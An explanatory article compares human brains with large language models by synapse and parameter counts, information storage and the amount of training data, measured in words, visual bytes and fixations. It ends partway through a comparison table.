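# Parameter-rich, data-poor brains and parameter-poor, data-rich neural networks

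## The comparison and the puzzle it poses

Artificial neural networks and human brains both learn by changing the strength of many connections, but they differ greatly in how much data they learn from per connection. The brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections and adjusts them over a few decades of experience. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has something like a trillion, and its developers train it on more text than a person reading non-stop could get through in hundreds of lifetimes. In this sense the brain is rich in parameters and poor in data, and the language model is the reverse.

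Some people take the contrast as a sign that brains have a better way of learning, and others as a sign that machines do. The contrast also matters for forecasts of advanced AI that use the brain to estimate how much computing power a machine would need.

### Parameters, synapses and training

A neural network calculates an answer from numbers that represent its input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The numbers pass through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters or weights, then adds up the results and passes the sum on, until the last layer produces the answer. The parameters start out random, and training changes them, so whatever the network has learned is stored in their values.

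A language model's input is text split into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In training, the model's error on each token, called its loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about ten bits.

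The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. This procedure, called gradient descent, is practical because of backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back through the network one layer at a time, finding the slope for every weight in a single sweep. A cruder method is to make small random changes to the weights and keep the ones that help. In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2006) estimated that backpropagation is more efficient than this method by a factor equal to the number of weights.

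An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Hinton's program of 2006 learned its first features from 50,000 images of handwritten digits over 100 epochs. Developers have usually trained language models for far fewer epochs because they had so much text. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. Using a weight once takes a multiplication and an addition, and the backward sweep takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, so training takes around six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a trillion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or less if the model uses only some of its weights on each token.

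The closest thing in a brain to a weight is a synapse, the point where one neuron passes signals to another. Synapses strengthen or weaken, and the pattern of connections changes, in response to signals at the synapse and a complex biochemical process. *Neocortical plasticity* (2019) describes lasting changes of this kind as the likely basis of learning and memory, and gives an estimate of 100 trillion synapses for the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

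Comparing brains with neural networks in this way starts from the assumption that one synapse counts as one parameter. Hinton (2011) made this assumption cautiously in *Machine learning for neuroscience*, saying that the brain "presumably" adjusts its parameters by changing the strength of synapses. The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan was less sure. In an interview quoted in KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA*, he said that we do not know how neurons learn, and asked whether they really do it through small changes in synaptic weights.

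### The ratio in round numbers

It is useful to compare brains and neural networks by their number of parameters per training example, counting each synapse as a parameter. For a brain, it is hard to define an example, but the simplest choice is one second of life. By age 32, a person has lived about a billion seconds, so 10¹⁴ synapses works out to about 100,000 synapses per second of life.

A fixation, the brief pause between eye movements, is a less arbitrary unit. The eyes move about three times a second (Rocki, 2016, *Towards Machine Intelligence*), and only about one degree of the retina gives a sharp image, so each pause brings a new patch of the world into focus. Three fixations a second for sixteen waking hours a day over eighty years comes to about five billion. Hinton gave a range of five to ten billion in a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, transcribed in AIhub's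 *What is AI?* (2022), and used the upper figure for convenience. Dividing 100 trillion synapses by ten billion fixations gives 10,000 synapses per fixation.

Hinton told the television journalist Scott Pelley, in an interview excerpted on the website Digital Scholarship, that even the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, or parameters. A reasonable round estimate for a large model's training text is ten trillion tokens, though developers seldom publish the figure for their newest models. Those figures give about a tenth of a parameter per token.

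| | Human brain | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable connections | about 10¹⁴ synapses | about 10¹² parameters |
| Data points | about 10¹⁰ fixations | about 10¹³ tokens |
| Parameters per data point | about 10,000 | about 0.1 |

The two ratios differ by a factor of about 100,000. The brain has a hundred times more connections than the model and a thousand times fewer data points. These figures are rough, but ordinary errors in them would still leave a large gap. With five billion fixations, the brain's ratio rises to 20,000. With a hundred trillion tokens, the model's ratio falls to 0.01 and the gap grows to a million.

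Counting words instead of pictures doesn't help much either. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for eighty years would read about ten billion words, roughly the same as the number of fixations. Real people read far less, so their ratio of parameters to data is even higher for language.

### Where the comparison comes from

Hinton (2005) made this kind of calculation well before it was applied to language models. *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* compares the roughly 10¹³ synapses of the human perceptual system with a few hundred million seconds of visual experience, which works out to tens of thousands of synapses per second. Hinton wanted to know where the settings of so many synapses could come from. Evolution receives only one number from each creature, its fitness, while a learner that follows gradients receives millions of bits every second. He suspected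 that evolution mainly supplied the learning algorithm and that the settings came from experience.

The version people usually quote is from November 2014, when Hinton answered questions on Reddit. He compared 10¹⁴ synapses with 10⁹ seconds of life and concluded that people must do a great deal of unsupervised learning. Supervised learning means learning to predict a label, such as the name of the object in a picture, while unsupervised learning means finding good ways to represent the input without being given labels.

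The argument depends on how little information a label contains. Hinton had noted in 2006 that a labelled example can carry no more information about the right answer than the logarithm of the number of possible classes. A word that picks out one kind of object among a thousand therefore carries about ten bits. If each synapse needed just one bit to set it, labels would have to arrive at 10,000 a second for a whole life, far faster than any parent could supply them. Only the senses could provide information that fast. Rocki reached the same conclusion by calculating that 10¹⁴ synapses have room to store about 10⁵ bits a second over 10⁹ seconds. He took the storage calculation from a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the conclusion from a lecture Hinton gave in 2003, so the reasoning long predates the Reddit session.

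The argument's weak point is its assumption that every synapse needs its own bit of data. This comes from a traditional rule in statistics that a model should have fewer parameters than there are bits in the data, because otherwise it can memorise the data. Hinton did not follow this rule. In the slides of his talk *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, he started from the same two numbers but argued that training cases are much harder to come by than synapses, so it makes sense to use many synapses on a task, provided some form of regularisation keeps the network from memorising. He suggested that noise might do this in the brain. Neurons send spikes at partly random moments, and he argued that strong noise in a big network has the same benefits as averaging the answers of many separate models, while making much better use of the hardware.

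Hinton also tried the brain's ratio on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. At about 10,000 parameters per image, a network needs roughly half a billion parameters. Hinton told Hanson, in the conversation AIhub published, that he had trained such a network with backpropagation and a few tricks, and that it worked. He explained that a network of that size very quickly gets every training image right, which leaves little to drive further changes. He gave no error rate, and recognising digits is one of the easiest tasks in the field, but the test is some evidence that thousands of parameters per example need not ruin learning.

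Language models have since changed the comparison, because learning without a teacher no longer separates brains from neural networks. These models meet the condition Hinton set for people in 2014, since the next token comes from the text itself and needs no human label. The description of the brain as short of data is also fairly recent. In 2019 the brain was usually contrasted with image-recognition networks, which learned from large sets of labelled pictures, for example a million photographs. *Neocortical plasticity* describes the visual cortex as having a much larger dataset than these networks, but with very few labels.

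Hinton's own interpretation also changed. By the time of the exchange with Pelley that Digital Scholarship excerpts, he thought a chatbot knew far more than a person despite having a hundredth as many connections, which suggested to him that it had a much better way of getting knowledge into them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, leans the other way in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), which proposes that people generalise well *because* their brains are hugely overparameterised (they have far more parameters than they need to fit their data exactly) and learn from small, varied experience. Branwen gives the essay a confidence rating of "unlikely".

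### What the gap could mean

The same few numbers have been used to argue that people learn mostly without teachers, that chatbots learn better than people, and that brains generalise in a way that machines do not. Whether each view is right depends on factors the numbers don't measure.

The contrast depends on the units, because a fixation and a token don't contain the same amount of data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites estimates that an image can be reduced to a few hundred or a thousand tokens. At a thousand tokens per fixation, ten billion fixations equal ten trillion tokens, which eliminates the difference in data and leaves only the hundredfold difference in connections. But one glance is often much like the last, so counting repeated views as new data overstates the brain's total. A synapse may also hold less information than a weight, or more.

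If a large gap remains, brains may use a different or better learning algorithm that lets them learn from little data, but there are other possible explanations. An ordinary algorithm could also learn from little data if it had an enormous number of parameters and enough regularisation. Evolution might also have done part of the learning in advance, in which case a lifetime's experience is only the last portion of the data.

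A learner that needs less data doesn't necessarily need less computation. Suppose, very crudely, that each synapse performs one operation per fixation and each weight performs one per token. The brain then performs 10¹⁴ × 10¹⁰, or 10²⁴, operations in total, and the language model performs 10¹² × 10¹³, or 10²⁵. These totals are within a factor of ten of each other, even though the two learners' ratios of parameters to data differ by a factor of 100,000.

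## What counts as a parameter in a brain and in a network

The round figure of 100 trillion synapses is close to what anatomists have measured in the neocortex, but is probably low for the whole brain. It is much less clear how many parameters those synapses should count as, partly because a computer can reuse one weight in thousands of places, while a brain has to grow a separate synapse for each place.

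### Counting synapses

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting those in small blocks of tissue and scaling up to the volume of the region the blocks came from. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports this calculation for five young men. The researchers sampled four regions of the neocortex under an electron microscope and estimated an average of 164 trillion synapses, with a variation between brains of about 17%. The brains came from autopsies, so the researchers also checked whether synapses disappear after death. They kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs in similar conditions for two days, and the density of synapses fell by 3.9%, which could have been chance. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a similar total of about 150 trillion.

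A more detailed check comes from a cubic millimetre of cortex that a surgeon removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. For *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues cut the block into about 5,000 slices, photographed each one with an electron microscope and trained software to find the synapses. After correcting for the software's errors, they estimated that the block had about 153 million synapses. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports about 16,000 neurons in the block, so each neuron had about 9,500 synapses on average.

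The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, although the three counting studies it compares had averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. At 9,500 synapses each, 16 billion neurons would have about 150 trillion synapses, close to the older count of 164 trillion. Scaling up the block by volume gives only 73 trillion, based on about 146 million synapses per cubic millimetre and roughly 500 cubic centimetres of grey matter. The two totals differ because neurons were only half as dense in the block as a total of 16 billion would imply. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which would make the total about 330 trillion. The count of 164 trillion could therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

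There is no direct count of the synapses in the whole human brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* found no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex, so it extrapolated from the neocortex, which takes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. These shares suggest that the whole brain has between 1.3 and 2.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex, or 180 to 320 trillion.

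A much larger figure of 700 trillion synapses also circulates, and AI Impacts suspects that it is a mistake. It comes from multiplying the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each, but BioNumbers' *Average number of synaptic connections each neocortical neuron has* lists that average for neocortical neurons only. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* reports that each granule cell has four or five excitatory inputs, so 70 billion of them would have only about 0.3 trillion in total.

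The cerebellum's other large group of synapses is on its Purkinje cells, which are few but very large. Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025), in *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, reviewed recent measurements and estimated that a human Purkinje cell has about 360,000 spines, the small bumps where it receives signals, and that about 93% of them have a synapse. They reject an older estimate of a million. Counts of the cells range from an average of 14.8 million in four women's brains, in *On the number of Purkinje cells in the human cerebellum* (1989), to as many as 27 million in a single cerebellum that Agashiwala et al. examined. Multiplying the number of cells by the synapses on each gives five to nine trillion synapses. The cerebellum has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but only a few per cent as many synapses as the neocortex.

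The number of neurons is less certain than most textbooks suggest. Goriely (2024) showed in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the standard figure of 86 billion rests on four brains, and that a second study of five brains gave an average of 67 billion. He concluded that the average could be between 61 and 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly affects the estimate of 164 trillion synapses, which came from tissue volume and synapse density, not from a neuron count.

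### A much lower estimate

A rough estimate based on the number of neurons gives a total about ten times lower. If each of the 16 billion neurons in the cortex has 1,000 synapses, the bottom of the usual range of 1,000 to 10,000, the cortex has 16 trillion synapses. This estimate uses the low end because the range describes pyramidal cells, the large neurons that make up most of the cortex, and the smaller cortical neurons probably have fewer synapses. The roughly four billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum add about four trillion, and the cerebellum adds at most one trillion. The whole brain then has around 20 trillion synapses, or 10 to 30 trillion allowing for error.

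The calculation does not discount synapses for noise or duplication, so the total is not a count of "effective" parameters. It is low mainly because 1,000 synapses per neuron is too few. Dividing 164 trillion synapses by 16 billion neurons gives about 10,000 per neuron, and that average already includes the smaller cells. The figure for the cerebellum is also too low, because it assumes only 10,000 to 100,000 synapses on each Purkinje cell.

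Some parts of the cortex may come closer to the low figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron than others. Researchers at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory found that neurons in the visual cortex of mice had two to five times more synapses than those in macaques, according to a University of Chicago news report. If human visual neurons are like the macaque's, an average from the temporal lobe overstates the number of synapses per neuron in visual areas. That could justify using different averages for different regions, but not using 1,000 for all of them.

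The same method gives a figure for language. Broca's area and Wernicke's area, long associated with producing and understanding speech, together cover about three of the fifty or so areas on a standard map of the cortex, or 6%. The estimate is then 400 to 700 million neurons, which at 1,000 synapses each makes 400 to 700 billion parameters. This is about the size of the largest language models of 2022, such as Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion. Since those models seemed roughly as good with language as people were, the match looked like evidence that one synapse is equivalent to about one parameter.

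This estimate has several problems. Six per cent of the cortex's 16 billion neurons is almost a billion, so 400 to 700 million corresponds to a smaller share, about 2.5% to 4.4%. The areas on the map also differ in size, so counting them is a poor way to measure volume. With 10,000 synapses per neuron instead of 1,000, the language regions would have 4 to 7 trillion synapses, or about 10 trillion if they take up 6% of the cortex.

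The comparison is also flawed because a language model's parameters hold everything it knows about history, chemistry and cooking, as well as grammar and vocabulary. In a person, most of that knowledge is probably outside the two language regions, which also do other work, such as controlling the muscles used in speech. Similar totals for a language region and a language model are therefore weak evidence about how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to.

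### Information per synapse and per weight

A more direct way to compare a synapse with a weight is by how many bits each can hold. The strength of a synapse increases with its size, because a larger contact has room for more receptors. Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used this to estimate how many different strengths a synapse can have. They searched electron-microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, for places where a single nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so any difference in their size measures how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

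The two members of each pair were nearly the same size. Synapse size varied by a factor of about 60 across the sample, and with differences that small within pairs, the range had room for about 26 distinguishable sizes. A synapse could therefore hold up to 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) later used information theory to estimate between about 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a language model's weights can store. They trained models of different sizes on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the amount of random data increased, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at a limit proportional to its number of parameters, about 3.6 bits for each one. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision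 instead of 16 raised the limit only slightly.

On these numbers, the neocortex could hold about 770 trillion bits and a trillion-parameter model about 3.6 trillion, a ratio of a little over 200. The ratio is about 160 when each synapse and each weight counts as one parameter, so counting bits instead makes little difference to the gap.

The two figures measure different things. The 4.7 bits reflect how many settings a synapse could have, and nobody knows how much of that capacity learning uses. The 3.6 bits are the information that training stored in each weight. Counting possible settings, as Bartol and colleagues did for synapses, would give 16 bits for a weight stored in 16 bits, more than three times the figure for a synapse. Comparing stored information would require a memorisation test for brains, which does not exist.

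Some synapses may also do very little. Masoli and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the spines on a Purkinje cell have no partner, another 78% have only weak or slow effects, and about 15% respond strongly. Many of a trained network's weights may do little as well, since engineers can often delete a large share of them without much loss in performance. A comparison that excludes weak synapses from the brain's total should therefore exclude such weights from the network's.

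### One weight in many places

Weight sharing is probably the best reason to think that a synapse should count as less than one parameter. Suppose a detector for vertical edges has 100 inputs. A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, stores the detector's 100 weights once and applies them at every place in the image. For 10,000 places, it does a million multiplications with 100 parameters. A brain that looks for edges at all 10,000 places at once needs a separate neuron for each, with its own 100 synapses. That adds up to a million synapses, but if every neuron has learned the same pattern, they hold no more information than the network's 100 weights.

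Transformers, the design behind current language models, also share weights. They apply the same parameters to every token, whether the input has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Image models based on transformers cut a picture into patches and process all the patches with the same weights. A network with separate weights for each position in a 1,000-token passage could need up to a thousand times as many parameters to do the same job.

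Computers can apply the same weights to every part of a scene because they keep the weights in memory and fetch them whenever they need them. A synapse connects only two particular neurons, so the brain can't use it somewhere else at the same moment. Neurons are also slow, firing at most a few hundred times a second, and people often need to recognise what they see within a fraction of a second. That leaves little time to pass each part of a scene through the same circuit in turn.

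The brain does have one way to reuse its synapses. With each fixation, the same circuits for central vision process a new patch of the scene, much as a convolutional network applies one detector across an image, but more slowly.

Image and speech models suggest that sharing parameters can greatly reduce the number needed. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, has about 890 million parameters and learned from about two billion images. Vision takes up roughly 30% of the human cortex, which would be about 50 trillion synapses. OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech almost as accurately as people do, has about 1.6 billion parameters. The hearing areas take up about 7% of the cortex, which would be over 10 trillion synapses.

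However, the visual cortex has to follow moving objects, combine input from two eyes and understand what is happening in a scene, and an image generator does none of this. Stable Diffusion also reuses its weights in another way, by running them many times to make one picture. The gap in size therefore comes partly from weight sharing and partly from the two systems' different tasks.

Duplicate detectors in vision can't account for most of the brain's synapses. If the visual cortex held 100 copies of everything it had learned, its 50 trillion synapses would count as only half a trillion parameters, but the rest of the cortex would still have about 115 trillion. To bring the total down to 16 trillion, the whole cortex would need to hold about ten copies of everything on average, including in the areas for planning, language and memory. Duplication should also matter less in later stages of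 vision, where neurons respond to a face or an object in much the same way wherever it appears. Nobody has measured how much duplication the whole cortex contains.

Weight sharing also affects how much each parameter learns from an example. In a convolutional network, the gradient for a shared weight is the sum of its gradients everywhere the network uses it, so one image can contribute thousands of terms. A synapse in one part of the visual cortex learns only from what appears in its own part of the visual field. If the brain has many copies of a detector, each copy has to learn from a small share of the data, unless evolution has already set it up.

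### What synapses have that weights lack

A synapse can also change over several timescales at once, which an ordinary weight can't. On a Purkinje cell, for example, synapses from parallel fibres (the thin axons of granule cells) respond more strongly to the second of two signals in quick succession, as Masoli and colleagues describe. Synapses from climbing fibres, which carry correction signals, respond much more weakly after a single signal. These short-term changes add to the lasting ones that store long-term memory. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and it keeps track of a conversation in temporary numbers that it calculates from the text. A synapse with a fast and a slow component might count as two parameters, but the fast one fades and can't add much to what a brain knows in the long run.

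Neurons also do more with their inputs than the units in a network, which only add them up. A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reviews evidence that dendrites in human cortical neurons can fire electrical spikes of their own, which can push the whole neuron to fire. One branch can therefore respond to a combination of inputs before the cell body adds anything together, so a single neuron may compute something that would take several units in a network.

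In *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity* (2024), Masoli, Sanchez-Ponce and colleagues built computer models of mouse and human Purkinje cells, which are neurons in the cerebellum. They based the models on detailed reconstructions of the cells and electrical recordings from living tissue. The dendrites of the simulated human cells could process about 51 input patterns, compared with 8 for the mouse cells.

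These results are about how neurons compute with their inputs, not how the brain stores what it has learned. Even if every neuron had 100 adjustable settings in its dendrites in addition to its 10,000 synapses, its parameter count would rise by only about 1%. Dendrites could make each synapse more useful without adding many parameters.

The brain also stores information in which neurons are connected, because each neuron in the cortex connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. In a trained network, the connections are usually part of the design, and training changes only their strengths. Choosing k partners from a pool of N neurons takes about k × log₂(eN/k) bits when k is much smaller than N, where e is about 2.72. With 7,000 partners and a pool of 20 billion neurons, that is about 23 bits per synapse, nearly five times the 4.7 bits for the synapse's strength.

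This is a generous estimate, because most connections are local and a neuron could never reach most of the cortex. If a neuron could choose only among 100,000 others, its wiring would hold about 5 bits per synapse. Shapson-Coe and colleagues also found rare cases in which one axon made up to 50 synapses on the same neuron, and these probably act more like one strong connection than 50 separate parameters.

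Learning sets only part of this wiring, because genes and chance guide much of a brain's early growth. But experience seems to affect which connections last. AI Impacts quotes an estimate that a three-year-old has about a quadrillion synapses and an adult between 100 and 500 trillion, so most early synapses disappear. If use determines which ones survive, the pattern of remaining synapses stores some of what a child learns. A network can store information in a similar way when training drives some of its weights to zero.

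### Model sizes and the remaining gap

The number of parameters in a language model is easier to define, but developers often keep it secret. OpenAI said that GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. It has never given a figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, and the best-known outside estimate is 1.8 trillion. The most reliable numbers come from models whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about one trillion.

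DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many groups of weights and use only a few of them on each token. A small part of the network selects which groups to use based on the token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters on each token, and Kimi K2 about 32 billion. The number of parameters used on a token determines how much computation that token needs, and the total number determines how much the model can store.

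A model's total parameter count is a better comparison with synapses than its active count. Dividing 164 trillion synapses by Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters gives a ratio of about 5,000, but this includes the brain's inactive synapses and leaves out the model's inactive parameters. Most synapses are inactive at any moment. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*, for example, describes granule cells as usually active only briefly after a sensory signal.

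The size of the gap then depends on what else we count. The table compares the neocortex with a trillion-parameter model. The second row is based on a guess that the cortex holds ten copies of everything it has learned. The last row adds the 4.7 bits for a synapse's strength to the 5 to 23 bits for its wiring, and uses 3.6 bits for each of the model's parameters.

| Counting rule | Neocortex | Language model | Gap |
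|---|---|---|---|
| One synapse counts as one parameter | 164 trillion | 1 trillion | about 160 times |
| Ten duplicate synapses count as one parameter | 16 trillion | 1 trillion | about 16 times |
| Bits of storage, including the wiring | 1,600 to 4,500 trillion bits | 3.6 trillion bits | about 450 to 1,250 times |

With ten billion fixations in a lifetime, the first two rules give the brain about 16,000 and 1,600 parameters per data point, while the model has about 0.1. A model with ten trillion parameters and the same training data would have one parameter per token, still far below the brain's lower figure. Weight sharing could reduce the contrast by a factor of ten, but the rest depends on whether a fixation is comparable to a token.

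## What counts as data, and how much a person gets

Whether people learn from little data depends on the unit used to measure it. A person gets tens of thousands of times fewer words than a large language model, but the raw bytes that flow from a person's eyes to the brain may outnumber the bytes in the model's text. Counting visual fixations gives a result somewhere in between, depending on how much data each glance counts as. The amount of information people can act on is tiny.

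### Words

Words are the easiest unit to compare because people and language models both learn from them. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts a soft ceiling of about a million words a month on the speech around a child. At that rate, a child hears 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by twenty. Reading two or three books a week for ten to fifteen years adds roughly ten million words a year, which brings the total at twenty to about 400 million. Children who grow up around little talk hear perhaps 100,000 words a month, and their total reaches only about 30 million by twenty if they hardly read.

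These totals are extrapolations from samples, because nobody records everything a child hears. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used about 2.8 million tokens of transcripts from videos recorded at home from the point of view of young children in 20 families. The largest family's share was 725,000 tokens, less than Frank's ceiling for a single month. CHILDES, the main archive of children's conversations, has about 29 million English words, half of what one five-year-old in a talkative home may have heard.

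A person who kept up Frank's highest rates until the age of eighty would get about 1.7 billion words, about a sixth of the ten billion they would get from reading non-stop.

Language models get far more. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, uses 30 trillion as the figure for a competitive model and considers that nearly all the freely available text on the internet, according to TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*. Ten trillion tokens is therefore a low estimate for recent models. Kimi K2 has about 0.06 parameters per training token, and the largest of those Qwen3 models, with 235 billion parameters, has less than 0.01.

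Some of this text is synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Moonshot used a model to reword some of its best documents, so that Kimi K2 would train on the same facts in different words. Rewording adds tokens but few new facts, so a token count can overstate how much information a corpus contains. Researchers who study child language also use synthetic text, because transcripts are scarce. Feng and colleagues supplemented their recordings with up to 200 million words of conversations between children and caregivers written by GPT-4.

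At about three-quarters of a word per token, the three companies' training sets contain 11 to 27 trillion words. That is roughly 30,000 to 70,000 times as many as Frank's well-read 20-year-old has encountered, and up to 900,000 times as many as a 20-year-old at the bottom of his range. Frank's estimate of the gap has grown with the models. In 2023 he put it at three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025) raised the top of the range to six. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* gives a smaller ratio, a thousand, but it compares a training set of only a trillion words with an average 13-year-old who has experienced about a billion.

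The brain looks very short of data when measured in synapses per word. The neocortex has 164 trillion synapses, or about 400,000 for each of 400 million words. Counting only the ten trillion or so synapses in the classic language areas still gives 25,000 per word.

### Bytes from the eyes

LeCun thinks that words are the wrong unit for measuring data, because children learn most of what they know by watching the world and acting in it. His 2024 calculation appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A language model trained on ten trillion tokens, at two bytes each, receives 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,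 more than 50 times as much as the model. Tho Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, breaks the 20 megabytes down into two eyes, a million nerve fibres from each, and ten bytes a second per fibre.

LeCun has since changed the figures for both text and video. According to TeamDay, his newer version uses 30 trillion tokens of text and a video rate of two megabytes a second.

| | 2024 version | Later version |
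|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 trillion tokens, 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 30 trillion tokens, about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Hours of seeing | 16,000 | 15,000 |
| Bytes per second | 20 million | 2 million |
| Visual data | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child compared with model | over 50 times as much | about the same |

At a 2026 conference in Paris, LeCun said that a four-year-old had taken in about as much data as all the text on the internet, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The estimate two years earlier had given the child more than 50 times as much data, and the difference disappeared mostly because of the lower rate.

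The lower rate is probably the better one. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated the most that an optic nerve could carry. Each eye sends out a million fibres, a strong stimulus can make them fire about 50 times a second on average, and each spike carries around two bits. That gives 100 million bits a second per eye, or 25 megabytes a second for both. LeCun's original 20 megabytes is close to that maximum, so it would hold only if strong stimuli drove the whole nerve throughout the child's waking hours. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* points to an estimate of 8.75 million bits a second per eye, or about two megabytes a second for both. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so adding them together counts much of it twice.

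At three fixations a second, LeCun's 20 megabytes a second is almost seven megabytes per fixation, about the size of a phone photo. OpenAI's first DALL·E, an image model from 2021, used far less. It represented a small picture as 1,024 tokens, which fit in about two kilobytes, although it lost some fine detail. These two measures of a glance differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and this difference causes most of the disagreement about whether brains are short of data.

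If each fixation counts as a thousand tokens, a four-year-old's 170 million fixations amount to about 170 billion tokens, around one per cent of what Kimi K2 was trained on. Only a lifetime of fixations comes close to a model's training text. Even then, a thousand tokens per fixation may be too high, because that is the figure for a whole picture and only the centre of a fixation is sharp.

### Ten bits a second

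Zheng and Meister, biologists at Caltech, estimated how much of this input a person can use, based on how fast people respond correctly in demanding tasks. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist handles about ten bits a second.

Tasks without much movement give similar results. A shuffled deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion who memorised one in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. A contestant who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed about five. Some everyday abilities have higher rates, at 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so ten is only a rough figure. But errors of this size hardly matter because the input is so much larger. The six million cone cells in one eye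 can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total, around a hundred million times more than people act on.

Someone who took in ten bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under four gigabytes. Zheng and Meister compare this with the storage capacity of the brain's synapses, which they estimate at 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. On these figures, the brain has over 15,000 bits of storage for every bit it learns. A trillion-parameter language model can store about 3.6 trillion bits, roughly a hundred times what a person would acquire in that lifetime. This fits Hinton's later view that chatbots know far more than people do.

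However, ten bits a second measures what people do with their input, and synapses may learn from input that never affects a decision. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds? (2026)* explains that the figure covers only differences that change a task's outcome, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key a little harder doesn't. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Language models also learn from far more than they will ever use in an answer, since every token they fail to predict changes their weights. A brain that constantly predicts what it will see or hear next could also learn from input it never uses.

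Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning adds very little. In an experiment they cite, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Natural scenes have edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but the kittens saw only a 40-degree range. Learning this new range perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

This calculation covers only one fact about the kittens' world, the direction of its edges. Learning to see also means learning what faces look like, how cloth folds and which objects tend to appear together. Stable Diffusion learned such things from pictures and stores them in about 890 million parameters. If each parameter holds 3.6 bits, as a language model's weights can, the total is about three billion bits. That is over a billion times more than the kittens' two bits, but only a tenth of the lifetime total that Zheng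 and Meister calculated. So even if people learn a lot from seeing, that total could be off by only a small factor.

The next table converts all these units to the same scale. Its figures for a person are based on eighty years of life, sixteen waking hours a day and two megabytes a second from the eyes. Each token is counted as two bytes of raw data, and each token of English as four bits of information. The language model has a trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data.

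| What counts as data | Lifetime total, in tokens | Synapses or parameters per token |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read, at Frank's highest rates | 2.3 billion | 70,000 |
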